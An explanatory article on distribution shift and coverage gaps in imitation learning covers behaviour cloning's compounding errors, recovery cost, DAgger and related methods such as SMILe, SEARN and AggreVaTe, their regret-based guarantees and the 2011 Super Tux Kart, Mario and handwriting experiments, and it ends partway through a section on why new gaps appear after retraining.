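# Distribution shift and coverage gaps in iterative imitation learning with expert queries

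## Why does a policy trained only on the expert's own path fail when it strays?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. The expert can be a person, a planning algorithm or another trained model. Engineers use imitation when a task is easy to show but hard to specify. Few drivers could write down the rule they follow when steering through a bend, for example, though most can do it. An early success was ALVINN, a driving system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that its neural network had 30 by 32 input units for the camera image, one hidden layer of five units and 30 output units for the steering, and that it drove a vehicle across North America.

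A person who drives well stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of a car halfway onto the verge. A network trained on them sooner or later steers a little wrong, reaches a position they don't cover, and steers worse. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, with first observing this problem in 1989, and notes that it keeps recurring in work on self-driving cars. Iterative methods, of which DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the best known, let the program act, ask the expert for the right action in the situations it reached, retrain it and repeat. Every retraining changes where the program goes, so examples that covered the last version may not cover the next.

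### A kart on a floating track

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this failure in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The kart moves at a fixed speed and the learner only steers. The state is what the learner observes before it acts, here a screen image reduced to 25 by 19 pixels. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The kart's policy is a simple weighted sum of the pixels' colour values, which gives a joystick position between −1 and 1 five times a second. The expert, whose actions the learner has to copy, is a human player.

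A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of the task, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. A lap of the track yields about 1,000 data points, so T is about 1,000 for a one-lap rollout. A policy's state distribution is how often it visits each state, averaged over the steps of its rollouts. For a competent human player, nearly all of these states are images of the road from near its middle.

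Behaviour cloning is supervised training on the expert's own rollouts, with no later queries. Osa and colleagues trace the name to a 1996 paper by Bain and Sammut. The human drives some laps, the computer stores each image with the matching joystick position, and a standard regression method fits the policy to those pairs. The designer cares about falls, but the learner does not observe the true cost of its actions, and a good player's laps would contain few falls to learn from. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which measures disagreement with the expert and stands in for the unknown task cost. For the kart, this loss is the squared difference between the learner's steering value and the human's. Where there are only a few possible actions, the theory mostly uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they agree.

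*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports that the cloned policy fell off the track three or four times a lap. Ross and colleagues found that training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the falls, because one good lap looks much like another. The linear controller was capable of handling the track, since it stopped falling after 15 rounds of DAgger, which adds the expert's actions for states that the learner itself has reached. Memorisation does not explain the falls either, because Bagnell reports that the policy's error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data. The policy therefore imitated the human well on images from the human's laps. This evidence covers only one track and one kind of controller, but the comparison is clean because the main difference between the policy that fell and the one that did not was where their training states came from.

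### Where the unfamiliar states come from

Suppose the cloned policy steers slightly too far left on a straight. A fifth of a second later, the kart is a little off centre and the policy receives an image that was rare in the human's laps. Because rare images contributed little to the regression loss, the next steering value is likely to be worse than the last and to lead to an even rarer image. Near the edge, the policy is extrapolating from images of the middle of the road.

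Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the trained policy visits. In most of machine learning, such a shift has an outside cause, such as a new camera or a change of season. Here the track, camera and physics stay the same from training to test, but the policy drives instead of the expert. An error on one bend changes the policy's next input, unlike a spam filter's error, which has no effect on the next message in the queue.

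A coverage gap is more local than distribution shift. It is a set of states that the current policy visits but for which the training data contain few or no expert labels, where a label is the expert's action in a given state. Shift can occur without a gap. If the expert drove on both sides of a lane and the policy keeps to the left, its state distribution has shifted, but it still visits states with expert labels and may drive well. Gaps do not always lead to failure either, since a policy can extrapolate correctly by luck or because the task is simple. A gap does harm when the policy acts wrongly in it and the wrong action keeps the policy there or leads it further in.

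Super Mario Bros., a second game in the same experiments, shows such a gap clearly. The expert was a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned policy sometimes came right up against an obstacle, a position the planner never occupied, and often got stuck there. More rollouts from the planner added more well-timed jumps but no examples of getting unstuck, and the distance Mario covered stopped improving.

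The learner should minimise its average surrogate loss over the states its own policy visits. Behaviour cloning instead minimises the average over the states the expert visits, because those are the states for which it has labels. Minimising the loss over the policy's own states is much harder, because changing the policy changes both its action in each state and which states count towards the average. When the dynamics are complex and unknown, the second effect can't be calculated, so one has to run the policy to observe it. Even if the loss in every state is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum, the average over the policy's own states may not be convex.

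### How much a small error rate can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. Let the task charge a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J be the expected total cost of a rollout. The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from the expert's distribution; this is the average 0-1 loss that behaviour cloning tries to make small. Then

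J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Until the learner makes its first mistake, it has taken the same actions the expert would have taken, so it is still on the expert's path, where the measured error rates apply. The chance that the first mistake falls on a given step is therefore at most the error rate at that step. These rates may vary, but they average ε over T steps, so they add up to Tε, and the chance that a rollout contains any mistake is at most Tε. A rollout without a mistake has no more cost than the expert's would have. In the worst case, a rollout with a mistake has a cost of 1 at every step from then on, which adds at most T. The expected added cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

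The last step is pessimistic because ε is an average over the expert's states and does not measure the learner's behaviour anywhere else. Two policies with the same ε can therefore behave in opposite ways once they leave the path.

With T = 100 (twenty seconds of driving for the kart) and ε = 0.001 (one wrong action in a thousand), the chance of any mistake in the rollout is at most 0.1, and the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. Suppose the error rate is the same at every step and the cost is the number of mistakes. In one extreme case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake, so every later action is also wrong. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) work through this case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and that step and the T − t steps after it are all wrong. Equivalently,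 step t is wrong if the first mistake has happened by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. This probability rises from 0.1 per cent at the first step to about 9.5 per cent at the hundredth, and summing it over all hundred steps gives about 4.9 expected mistakes. At the other extreme, the learner is back on the expert's path at the next step, so each step carries only its own one-in-a-thousand risk, and the expected number of mistakes is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

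So the same error rate on the expert's states is compatible with 4.9 expected mistakes or with 0.1, and the distance between the two widens as the task gets longer:

| Extra cost with ε = 0.001 | T = 100 | T = 200 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, T²ε | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Expected mistakes, learner never recovers | 4.9 | 18.8 | 368 |
| Expected mistakes, learner recovers at the next step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

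Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps doubles the mistakes of the learner that recovers and nearly quadruples those of the learner that does not. In the last column, which is roughly one lap of the kart track, the bound equals T, the most mistakes a rollout can contain, so it rules nothing out. At that length, a policy that agrees with the expert on 99.9 per cent of the expert's states may still make mistakes for more than a third of the lap.

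Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, a measure of how long any one mistake can propagate, rather than as a literal count of steps. For example, a lorry driver makes many steering decisions in a day, but a wobble at nine in the morning doesn't affect the afternoon's driving.

### Recovery cost

To capture the contrast between 4.9 and 0.1, we need a measure of how forgiving a task is. The recovery cost, μ, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The added cost is the expert's cost over the rest of the rollout when it is forced to take one wrong action, minus its cost from the same state without that interference. μ is the largest such difference over all states, actions and steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, μ lies between 0 and T.

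On an ordinary road, μ is small because one bad steering command lasts a fifth of a second and moves the kart slightly to one side, and a competent driver corrects it within a few steps. More generally, Ross and colleagues state that μ stays constant however long the task goes on if, a few steps after an error, the expert is back among the states it would have occupied anyway. When the cost is a count of disagreements with the expert, μ is at most 1, because an expert does not disagree with itself.

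On a floating track, μ can be of order T. If a kart that leaves the road keeps falling until the end of the rollout, a single wrong action at the edge early in the lap loses nearly all the remaining steps, and even an expert could not recover. (The real game puts the kart back in the middle of the track.) *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) reduces this situation to a toy task named CLIFF, in which one mistake can leave the learner permanently stuck. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, call tasks with such an absorbing bad state pathological, because in practical situations such as driving, an expert can often recover from a local mistake and still do well.

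A cloned policy can fail even when μ is small, because the definition of μ has the expert take over after an error, whereas in a rollout the learner stays in control. Both the kart's falls and Mario's obstacles were recoverable: the game reset the kart, and the planner would presumably have found a way over an obstacle if it had ever been up against one. The cloned policies failed because they had no expert labels for those situations. In LOOP, a second toy task from *Of Moments and Matching*, the learner can enter a state that no expert demonstration covers and make errors there for the rest of the horizon. A small μ improves the bound from T²ε to μTε only if ε is the learner's error rate on the states it visits itself, and behaviour cloning does not ensure that this rate is low.

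### What the worst case covers

The quadratic bound is tight, in the sense that there are tasks on which a policy with error rate ε does pay an extra cost that grows with T². Ross and colleagues cite two. One comes from Kääriäinen, who in 2006 considered a program that predicts a sequence item by item, trains with the correct previous item as input, and at test time has to use its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes over T items can then reach

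T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 is about 4.7. The formula matches a simple picture with two possible outputs: one wrong item makes all the following ones wrong, until a second error happens to flip the sequence back. That second flip is why the figure comes out slightly below 4.9.

The other example is Ross and Bagnell's own, where the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's, plus T²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that a task with three states is enough to make the bound tight. The expression can be read as a policy that errs at the first step with probability εT, incurring the full cost of T, and otherwise matches the expert throughout. In the numbers used above, that is a 10 per cent chance of failure at step one and perfect imitation at the other 99 steps, which averages out to the same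 ε of 0.001. The expected extra cost is then the full 10, twice what an evenly spread error rate produces. Early mistakes add the most cost, and an average over steps hides them. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) also finds quadratic growth in tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ makes later costs count for less and the worst case grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

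The worst case does not apply to every task, and training may not produce it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's own example, behaviour cloning performs as well as the expert once it has seen a single expert rollout. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε can fall behind the expert by an amount quadratic in T, but it doesn't establish whether a sensible learner would end up with that policy. Other constructions do defeat every learner, and newer analyses find conditions under which the gap between cloning and the expert grows only linearly with T.

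How failure is counted also matters. If a task ends in plain success or failure, a rollout can fail only once, however many wrong actions follow the first, and *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) derives a bound of Tε for that case, which is 0.1 in the running example. In other tasks, the learner's actions have little effect on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess at the previous letter as one of its inputs. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82 per cent of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 per cent, even though the program had only its own guesses at test time, and training on those guesses raised it to 85.5 per cent. The distribution shift lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, because a wrong guess changed only a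 small part of the next input and the program could still see the image of the next letter.

The bound can also understate how quickly errors grow when actions are continuous. It counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice among a few buttons. But a learner almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly, so the natural measure is how far off the angle is. For a class of simple cloning algorithms with continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small training errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the expert's demonstrations are far longer than the task or infinitely long.

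## How does querying the expert on the learner's states work, and what does it guarantee?

Iterative methods alternate between running the learner's policy and retraining it, because retraining changes which states the policy visits and therefore which states need labels. Each request for the expert's action in a state is an expert query. The main early methods differ in whether they carry finished policies, a mixture of policies, or the data from one round to the next.

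### Forward training, SMILe and SEARN

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, uses a separate policy for each time step. The learner first trains a policy for step 1 on labelled starting states. It then runs that policy for one step, asks the expert to label the states it reaches, and trains a policy for step 2 on those labels. In round t, it runs the t − 1 finished policies and trains the next one. The distribution of states at step t depends only on the policies for earlier steps, which no longer change. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution it will meet in use, and its training loss estimates its loss on the learner's own states.

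The method must train T policies in order. One lap of the kart track would require about 1,000 policies, and training could not stop halfway, because the learner would have no policy for the second half of the lap.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), from the same paper, works for any horizon. It starts with a policy that queries the expert at every step and takes the action the expert gives. In round n, the learner trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture visits, then moves probability α(1 − α)^(n−1) from the expert to the new policy. After n rounds, the expert chooses each action with probability (1 − α)^n. When training ends, the learner removes the expert and rescales the other policies' probabilities to sum to one. The mixture picks a policy at random at every step, so a single rollout contains actions from many policies.

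With a small α, the mixture and the states it visits change little in each round. The guarantee needs α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T, which is tens of thousands for T = 100, ignoring constants. The oldest policy also keeps the largest share of the mixture. It was trained on the expert's states, so it is an ordinary behaviour clone, and with α = 0.1 it still chooses about 11 per cent of the actions after 20 rounds. At the kart's five actions a second, the clone chooses a steering command roughly every 1.8 seconds.

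SMILe resembles SEARN, an algorithm that Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) developed in *Search-based Structured Prediction* for outputs with many linked parts, such as a part of speech for every word in a sentence. SEARN makes the predictions in sequence, using earlier ones as inputs to later ones. Its initial policy takes the correct answers from the training data, so it serves as the expert. In each round, SEARN runs the current mixture of policies over the training examples. At every state it reaches, it tries each possible action, lets the mixture complete the output, and records the loss. An action's cost is its loss minus the lowest loss of any action at that state. SEARN then trains a classifier on these costs and adds it to the mixture with a fixed share. After the last round, it removes the initial policy.

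According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), SEARN's guarantee holds for a share of 1/T³ and at most 2T³ ln T rounds. This limit is about 2,100 rounds for an eight-letter word and 9.2 million for T = 100, so in practice people use far larger shares than the theory covers. SEARN also requires trying every action from the same state, which is easy with a sentence in memory but hard with a vehicle that would have to return to the same spot each time.

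### DAgger, line by line

DAgger keeps the data and discards the mixture. In its pseudocode, π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ is the learner's policy in round i, and N is the number of rounds. Ross and colleagues give these steps:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a data-collection policy πᵢ that carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ at each step and π̂ᵢ's action otherwise.
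3. Run πᵢ for one or more rollouts of T steps.
4. Record every state visited, together with the expert's action in it.
5. Add these pairs to D and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on validation.

The expert labels every state in the rollout, whether it or the learner acted there, and with probability βᵢ it also chooses the next action. When βᵢ is zero, the expert only labels. The learner then does all the steering, even if the kart leaves the track, while the human expert supplies the correct joystick position for each image.

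β₁ is usually set to 1, so the expert chooses every action in the first round and the data are the same as for behaviour cloning. The simplest schedule then sets β to zero for all later rounds, while a gradual schedule such as βᵢ = 0.5^(i−1) halves it each round. Letting the expert act early on helps because the first policies, trained on few labels, may reach states that later policies never visit, and labels for those states are partly wasted. The theory requires only that the average of the βᵢ tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

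Step 6 is ordinary supervised training with any suitable algorithm, and it produces a single deterministic policy. This simplicity may help explain why DAgger is still taught. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as one of three foundational methods of deep imitation learning.

### From loss on the learner's own states to task cost

The proof of DAgger's guarantee first shows that a policy with a small loss on the states it visits has a task cost close to the expert's, and then shows that DAgger finds such a policy.

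Suppose a policy π disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states π itself visits. Let h_t be a hybrid that follows π for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so that h_0 is the expert and h_T is π. The difference in cost between π and the expert is then a sum of T small changes:

J(π) − J(π*) = Σ [J(h_t) − J(h_{t−1})], for t = 1 to T.

Both hybrids in a bracket follow π up to step t − 1, so they arrive at step t with the same distribution of states, which is π's own. There, h_t takes π's action and h_{t−1} takes the expert's, and the expert controls both from then on. If the two actions agree, the bracket is zero. If they differ, it is at most μ, by the definition of the recovery cost. Each bracket is therefore at most μ times the probability of disagreement at step t, and those probabilities add up to Tε:

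J(π) ≤ J(π*) + μTε.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1. Behaviour cloning with the same error rate on the expert's states has a bound of 10. If one mistake can ruin the whole rollout, μ equals T and both bounds are 10, so querying the expert improves the bound only on tasks where the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

The argument also works with a surrogate loss in place of the probability of disagreement, provided the surrogate is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. The hinge loss, which Ross and colleagues used to train Mario's button presses, meets this condition. The squared steering error used for the kart does not, because a command that differs from the human's by 0.1 has a 0-1 loss of 1 but a squared loss of only 0.01. So for the kart, the theory bounds the steering error on the learner's own states but not the number of falls.

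### Retraining as online learning

The second half of the proof borrows from online learning, the study of predictions made in rounds where the learner must commit itself before it sees each round's loss. The losses can vary arbitrarily from round to round. In imitation, the loss of a policy π in round i is its average surrogate loss over the states visited in that round:

ℓᵢ(π) = average of ℓ(s, π) over states s that πᵢ visits.

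In the first case, the expert never acts, so πᵢ = π̂ᵢ. Then ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the loss of π̂ᵢ on its own states, which must be small for the first half of the proof to hold.

Regret is the learner's total loss over N rounds minus the total loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Let γ_N be the regret divided by N, and let ε_N be that best policy's average loss over the same rounds. The average of the learner's losses on its own states is then ε_N + γ_N. At least one of the N policies must do no worse than this average, so its loss on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.

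A no-regret algorithm is one for which γ_N tends to zero as N grows. DAgger's rule of training on all the data so far is called Follow-the-Leader, because each round uses the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. Follow-the-Leader has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. The data from round i can then move the loss-minimizing policy only by an amount of order 1/i, so the policy trained before the round is almost as good on that round's data as the policy trained after it. These differences in loss add up to order log N, so the average regret falls roughly as (log N)/N.

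The regret bound holds even if the state distribution changes sharply after every retraining, because Follow-the-Leader's guarantee applies to any sequence of strongly convex losses.

### Where β enters

When the expert acts with probability βᵢ, the labelled states come from the mixed policy πᵢ, whereas the guarantee concerns π̂ᵢ acting alone. Ross and colleagues bound the difference with a short lemma. The chance that the expert takes no action in T steps is (1 − βᵢ)^T, and in those rollouts the mixed policy behaves exactly like π̂ᵢ. Its state distribution is therefore

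d(πᵢ) = (1 − βᵢ)^T d(π̂ᵢ) + [1 − (1 − βᵢ)^T] d,

where d is the distribution in rollouts where the expert acted at least once. The distance between two distributions, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all states, is never more than 2. The distance between d(πᵢ) and d(π̂ᵢ) is thus at most 2[1 − (1 − βᵢ)^T], which is at most 2Tβᵢ.

For T = 100 and β = 0.001, the expression in brackets gives 0.19 and the simpler bound gives 0.2. Once β reaches 1/T, or one expected intervention per rollout, the simpler bound reaches 2 and is uninformative. This is because, in the worst case, a single expert action could send the rest of the rollout through different states.

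The lemma enters the proof at the point where the loss on the labelled states has to stand in for the loss on π̂ᵢ's own states. If ℓ_max is the largest possible loss in a state, the substitution adds at most 2ℓ_max · min(1, Tβᵢ) in round i. Averaging over the rounds gives

(2ℓ_max / N) · [n_β + T · Σ βᵢ],

where n_β is the last round with β above 1/T and the sum runs over the rounds after it. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, prove a sharper inequality for averages under two distributions, which would halve this term.

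With T = 100 and ℓ_max = 1, the formula gives these values for three schedules that Ross and colleagues tried:

| Expert's share in round i | Term after 20 rounds | Term after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the first round, then 0 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.5^(i−1) | 0.86 | 0.017 |
| 0.9^(i−1) | 2.00 | 0.107 |

Since no loss can exceed 1 here, the value of 2 makes the guarantee uninformative for the slowest schedule after 20 rounds. In the worst-case analysis, the expert's help during data collection only raises the bound, except insofar as it produces better data and so lowers ε_N.

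### Finite samples

So far, the learner has known its exact average loss in each round. In practice it runs m rollouts per round and sees only the states in them. For each rollout, take the difference between the policy's true average loss and its average loss on that rollout. Given everything that happened before, each difference has a mean of zero, because the learner fixed the policy before it sampled the rollout. A sequence of this kind is a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far its average can stray from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the complete bound is

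loss of the best policy on its own states ≤ ε̂_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max / N) · [n_β + T · Σ βᵢ] + ℓ_max · √(2 log(1/δ) / (mN)).

Here ε̂_N is the loss of the best single policy on the collected labelled data, which the learner can measure, and γ_N is the average regret on the same data. If the loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, the extra task cost is at most μT times the right-hand side.

The last term depends on the number of rollouts, mN, not the number of labelled states, because consecutive states within a rollout are far from independent. With one rollout per round, δ = 0.05 and ℓ_max = 1, the term is 0.55 after 20 rounds and 0.077 after 1,000. For T = 100, it takes about 60,000 rollouts to reduce the term to 1/T, so that it adds no more than μ to the task cost. Ross and colleagues expect that an analysis using strong convexity would give a much lower number.

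### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound holds for the best policy in the sequence, or for one that the learner picks at random before each rollout and keeps throughout. Ross and Bagnell (2014) note that it holds for the last policy only if the distribution of visited states converges. For example, if 19 of 20 policies are perfect and the last is wrong in every state it visits, the average loss is still only 0.05. The method therefore needs the validation in step 7 of the algorithm, which requires running the candidate policies and either measuring the task cost or asking the expert for more labels.

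The proof also doesn't guarantee that ε_N is small. If the expert is realizable, meaning that the learner's model can represent its policy, ε_N is zero. Otherwise it can be large, because one policy has to fit all the states collected over the rounds, including those that only a poor early policy reached. ε_N can therefore be high even if the learner does well on the states that matter. With T = 100 and μ = 1, an ε_N of 0.05 allows an extra cost of 5 even after infinitely many rounds. ε_N also depends on which policies training produces, so nobody can calculate it before the run.

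The third condition is that the learner must be no-regret. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than in earlier reductions, which needed only a good classifier. Ridge regression and regularised linear classifiers satisfy it because their losses are strongly convex. Decision trees and neural networks generally do not, because their losses are not convex in their parameters, so for them the guarantee depends on regret happening to be low.

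### Li and Zhang's counterexample

When there are only a few possible actions, the natural loss is the 0-1 loss, which is not convex. Online learning has algorithms that keep regret low in this case by choosing policies at random. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that these algorithms can fail in imitation learning. For every horizon of three steps or more, there is a task in which any learner that picks its policies from the original class, even at random, has regret that grows in proportion to N, so its average regret never goes to zero.

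Their example has a start state and two side states, left and right. Going left at the start puts the learner in the left state for the rest of the rollout, and going right puts it in the right state. The expert goes left at the start, but answers "right" in the left state and "left" in the right state. The learner can choose between only two policies, "always left" and "always right". With T = 100, "always left" spends 99 steps in the left state and is wrong at every one of them. On the same 100 states, "always right" would have made one mistake. But if the learner switches to "always right", it ends up in the right state and is wrong at all 100 steps. "Always left" would have made no mistakes on those states.

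So the policy the learner runs always has a loss of at least 0.99, while the better of the two in hindsight has an average loss of at most 0.5. DAgger with 0-1 loss would fail in this way. It would pick "always right" after a first round driven by the expert, "always left" after the second, and "always right" again after the third. Choosing the policy by coin toss before each round doesn't help, because the states depend on which policy the coin selects. Standard online learning guarantees for random choices assume that the losses don't depend on the outcome of the draw, and here they do.

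The theorem does not contradict the result of Ross and colleagues, which is conditional on low regret and in its main case uses a strongly convex surrogate loss. But it does show that low regret can't be taken for granted. A convex surrogate restores low regret, but Li and Zhang point out that when no policy in the class matches the expert, minimising the surrogate can select a very different classifier from minimising the actual number of errors. The ε_N in the guarantee then measures surrogate loss, which may be much larger than the actual error rate.

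Li and Zhang's remedy is LOGGER, a framework that mixes policies at every step instead of once per round. In the example, an even mixture is wrong half the time in every state, so its loss is 0.5, the same as that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The loss is also linear in the mixture's weights, so standard algorithms can achieve regret of order √N. If the learner instead draws one policy at the start of a rollout and keeps it, it ends up in one side state with the wrong policy and makes 99 harmful mistakes, compared with an average of 49.5 for the step-by-step mixture. LOGGER brings back the random mixing of SMILe and SEARN, which DAgger had removed, to control regret without a convex surrogate.

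Keeping a weight for every policy in a large class is impractical. LOGGER's efficient versions avoid this by repeatedly running an ordinary classification algorithm on the data plus some random artificial examples. They need a small set of states on which any two policies in the class disagree at least once. A follow-up, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), calls this a strong assumption, known to hold for only a few classes, such as linear ones. It offers a no-regret algorithm for discrete actions and general policy classes. The no-regret learning that DAgger's proof assumes is therefore achievable in more settings than Follow-the-Leader alone would allow, but with a different algorithm from the one most people run.

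Dynamic regret is a stricter standard that compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round. Li and Zhang show that an efficient algorithm with low dynamic regret for LOGGER's mixtures would also efficiently find approximate equilibria in two-player games, which computer scientists believe is intractable.

### AggreVaTe: costs in place of labels

DAgger's surrogate loss counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so it can favor a worse policy when the learner can't avoid all mistakes. In their 2014 paper, Ross and Bagnell give the example of driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always goes straight, which is very easy to copy. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately may therefore have a lower imitation loss than one that stays on the road but makes occasional small steering errors.

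AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains on the expert's cost-to-go instead of the expert's action. The cost-to-go is the total cost from a given step to the end of the rollout if the expert takes over after one specified action. To collect one example, the learner runs its current policy up to a randomly chosen step t and tries some action there. The expert then takes control until the end, and the learner records the state, the step, the action and the cost that followed. As in DAgger, the learner adds the new examples to all the old ones. It then trains a policy to choose actions with a low expected cost-to-go. One simple way is to fit a regression that predicts the cost-to-go of each action and pick the action with the lowest prediction.

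The proof uses the same chain of hybrids. For DAgger, each bracket in the sum was at most μ times the chance of a disagreement. AggreVaTe minimises the difference in cost inside the bracket directly, so a harmless deviation costs nothing and driving off the cliff costs what it really costs. The resulting bound is

J(best policy) ≤ J(π*) + T · (ε_class + ε_regret) + a term for β that vanishes as N grows.

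Here, ε_regret is again the average regret, and ε_class is the smallest average excess in cost-to-go, relative to the best action in each state, that any single policy in the class achieves over all the rounds. The factor μ no longer appears because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake.

AggreVaTe needs more information than DAgger, because someone has to observe the costs and the expert has to be able to take over in the middle of a rollout. It is also slow, since each rollout gives one example, where DAgger would get T labels. The slow data collection matters less when a computer can quickly calculate the expert's cost-to-go, as it often can in structured prediction. With uniformly random exploration and the regression method, the bound on extra cost grows with the square root of the regression error, so for two actions and T = 100, an error of 0.0001 still allows an extra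 cost of about 2.8. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so its cost-to-go is lower there, and AggreVaTe will favour that road even if no policy available to the learner can stay on it. The learner may fall although it could have driven the long road safely. SEARN in its original form measures the cost of continuing with the current policy, so it takes the learner's limits into account. In practice, its users often substitute the expert's cost-to-go, a shortcut that AggreVaTe's analysis justifies.

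### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with behaviour cloning, SMILe and, on two of three tasks, SEARN. In Super Tux Kart, DAgger and SMILe each ran for 20 rounds of one lap, and the expert drove only the first lap for DAgger. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. SMILe, with α = 0.1, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to the randomness of SMILe's policy mixture, which sometimes picks a bad action, and describe DAgger's driving as smoother.

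The handwriting task used about 6,600 words with 52,000 characters, split into ten parts. Each part served once as the test set while the other nine were used for training. DAgger beat supervised training by about two percentage points, the smallest of its advantages. SEARN did about as well as DAgger when the new policy's share was 1, meaning it fully replaced the old policy in each round. With a share of 0.1, both SEARN and SMILe did significantly worse than DAgger. Replacing the whole policy was safe here because a new policy barely changes the inputs it receives.

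In Super Mario Bros. the same full replacement was unstable. Each round had 5,000 data points, and the learner used 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen to decide whether to press each of four buttons. Performance was measured by the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. All the iterative methods eventually learned to get past the obstacles that stopped the cloned policy, because their own policies had been stuck there and the planner had labelled those states. DAgger outperformed SMILe and every version of SEARN that Ross and colleagues tried.

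DAgger reached a distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of actions halved each round and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. This is weak evidence for gradual schedules, because the gap is less than 2 per cent and 0.5 was the best of nine decay rates tested. Ross and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. When the expert never acts, an early policy can spend most of a rollout stuck against one obstacle and fill the dataset with nearly identical states. An occasional expert action frees Mario, and the rest of the rollout yields labels for other parts of the stage. With a decay rate of 0.9, the expert still chose about 13 per cent of the actions in round 20, and the distance was still rising when the experiment stopped.

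These results are for the policy each round produced, and training ran for only 20 rounds. The theorem applies to the best policy across rounds and requires a number of rounds that grows with the horizon. In the games, DAgger used small linear models and an expert that could label every state, and it did better than its worst-case bound guarantees.

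## Why do new coverage gaps appear after each round of retraining?

A coverage gap depends on both the training data and the states the current policy visits. DAgger never discards a label, so the set of states its data cover cannot shrink, but retraining changes which states the policy visits. At least five mechanisms open new gaps, and several can operate in the same run.

### Passing one stage exposes the next

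Suppose a task has ten consecutive stages and each round is one rollout. The learner starts with no labels for the positions in which it arrives at each stage. It passes an unlabelled stage with probability p, and otherwise the rollout ends there. The expert then labels every stage the learner reached, including the one where it failed, and the learner always passes those stages afterwards.

The learner reaches each stage without labels for it exactly once. Each of the first nine stages adds a round if the learner fails on that first visit, which happens with probability 1 − p. Reaching all ten stages therefore takes 1 + 9(1 − p) rounds on average, which is 5.5 rounds for p = 0.5 and 9.1 for p = 0.1. If the learner fails at stage three, more labels for stage three will get it to stage four, but it will still have no labels for stage four.

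The success rate reflects little of this progress. With p = 0.5, a learner with labels for five stages completes the task in only 3 per cent of rollouts, and one with labels for eight stages in 25 per cent. More rollouts per round help if the failures vary. With p = 0.1, at least one of ten independent rollouts gets past the next unlabelled stage with probability 0.65, but ten identical rollouts all fail in the same place. The example only illustrates the mechanism, and it optimistically assumes that one round of labels fixes a stage permanently.

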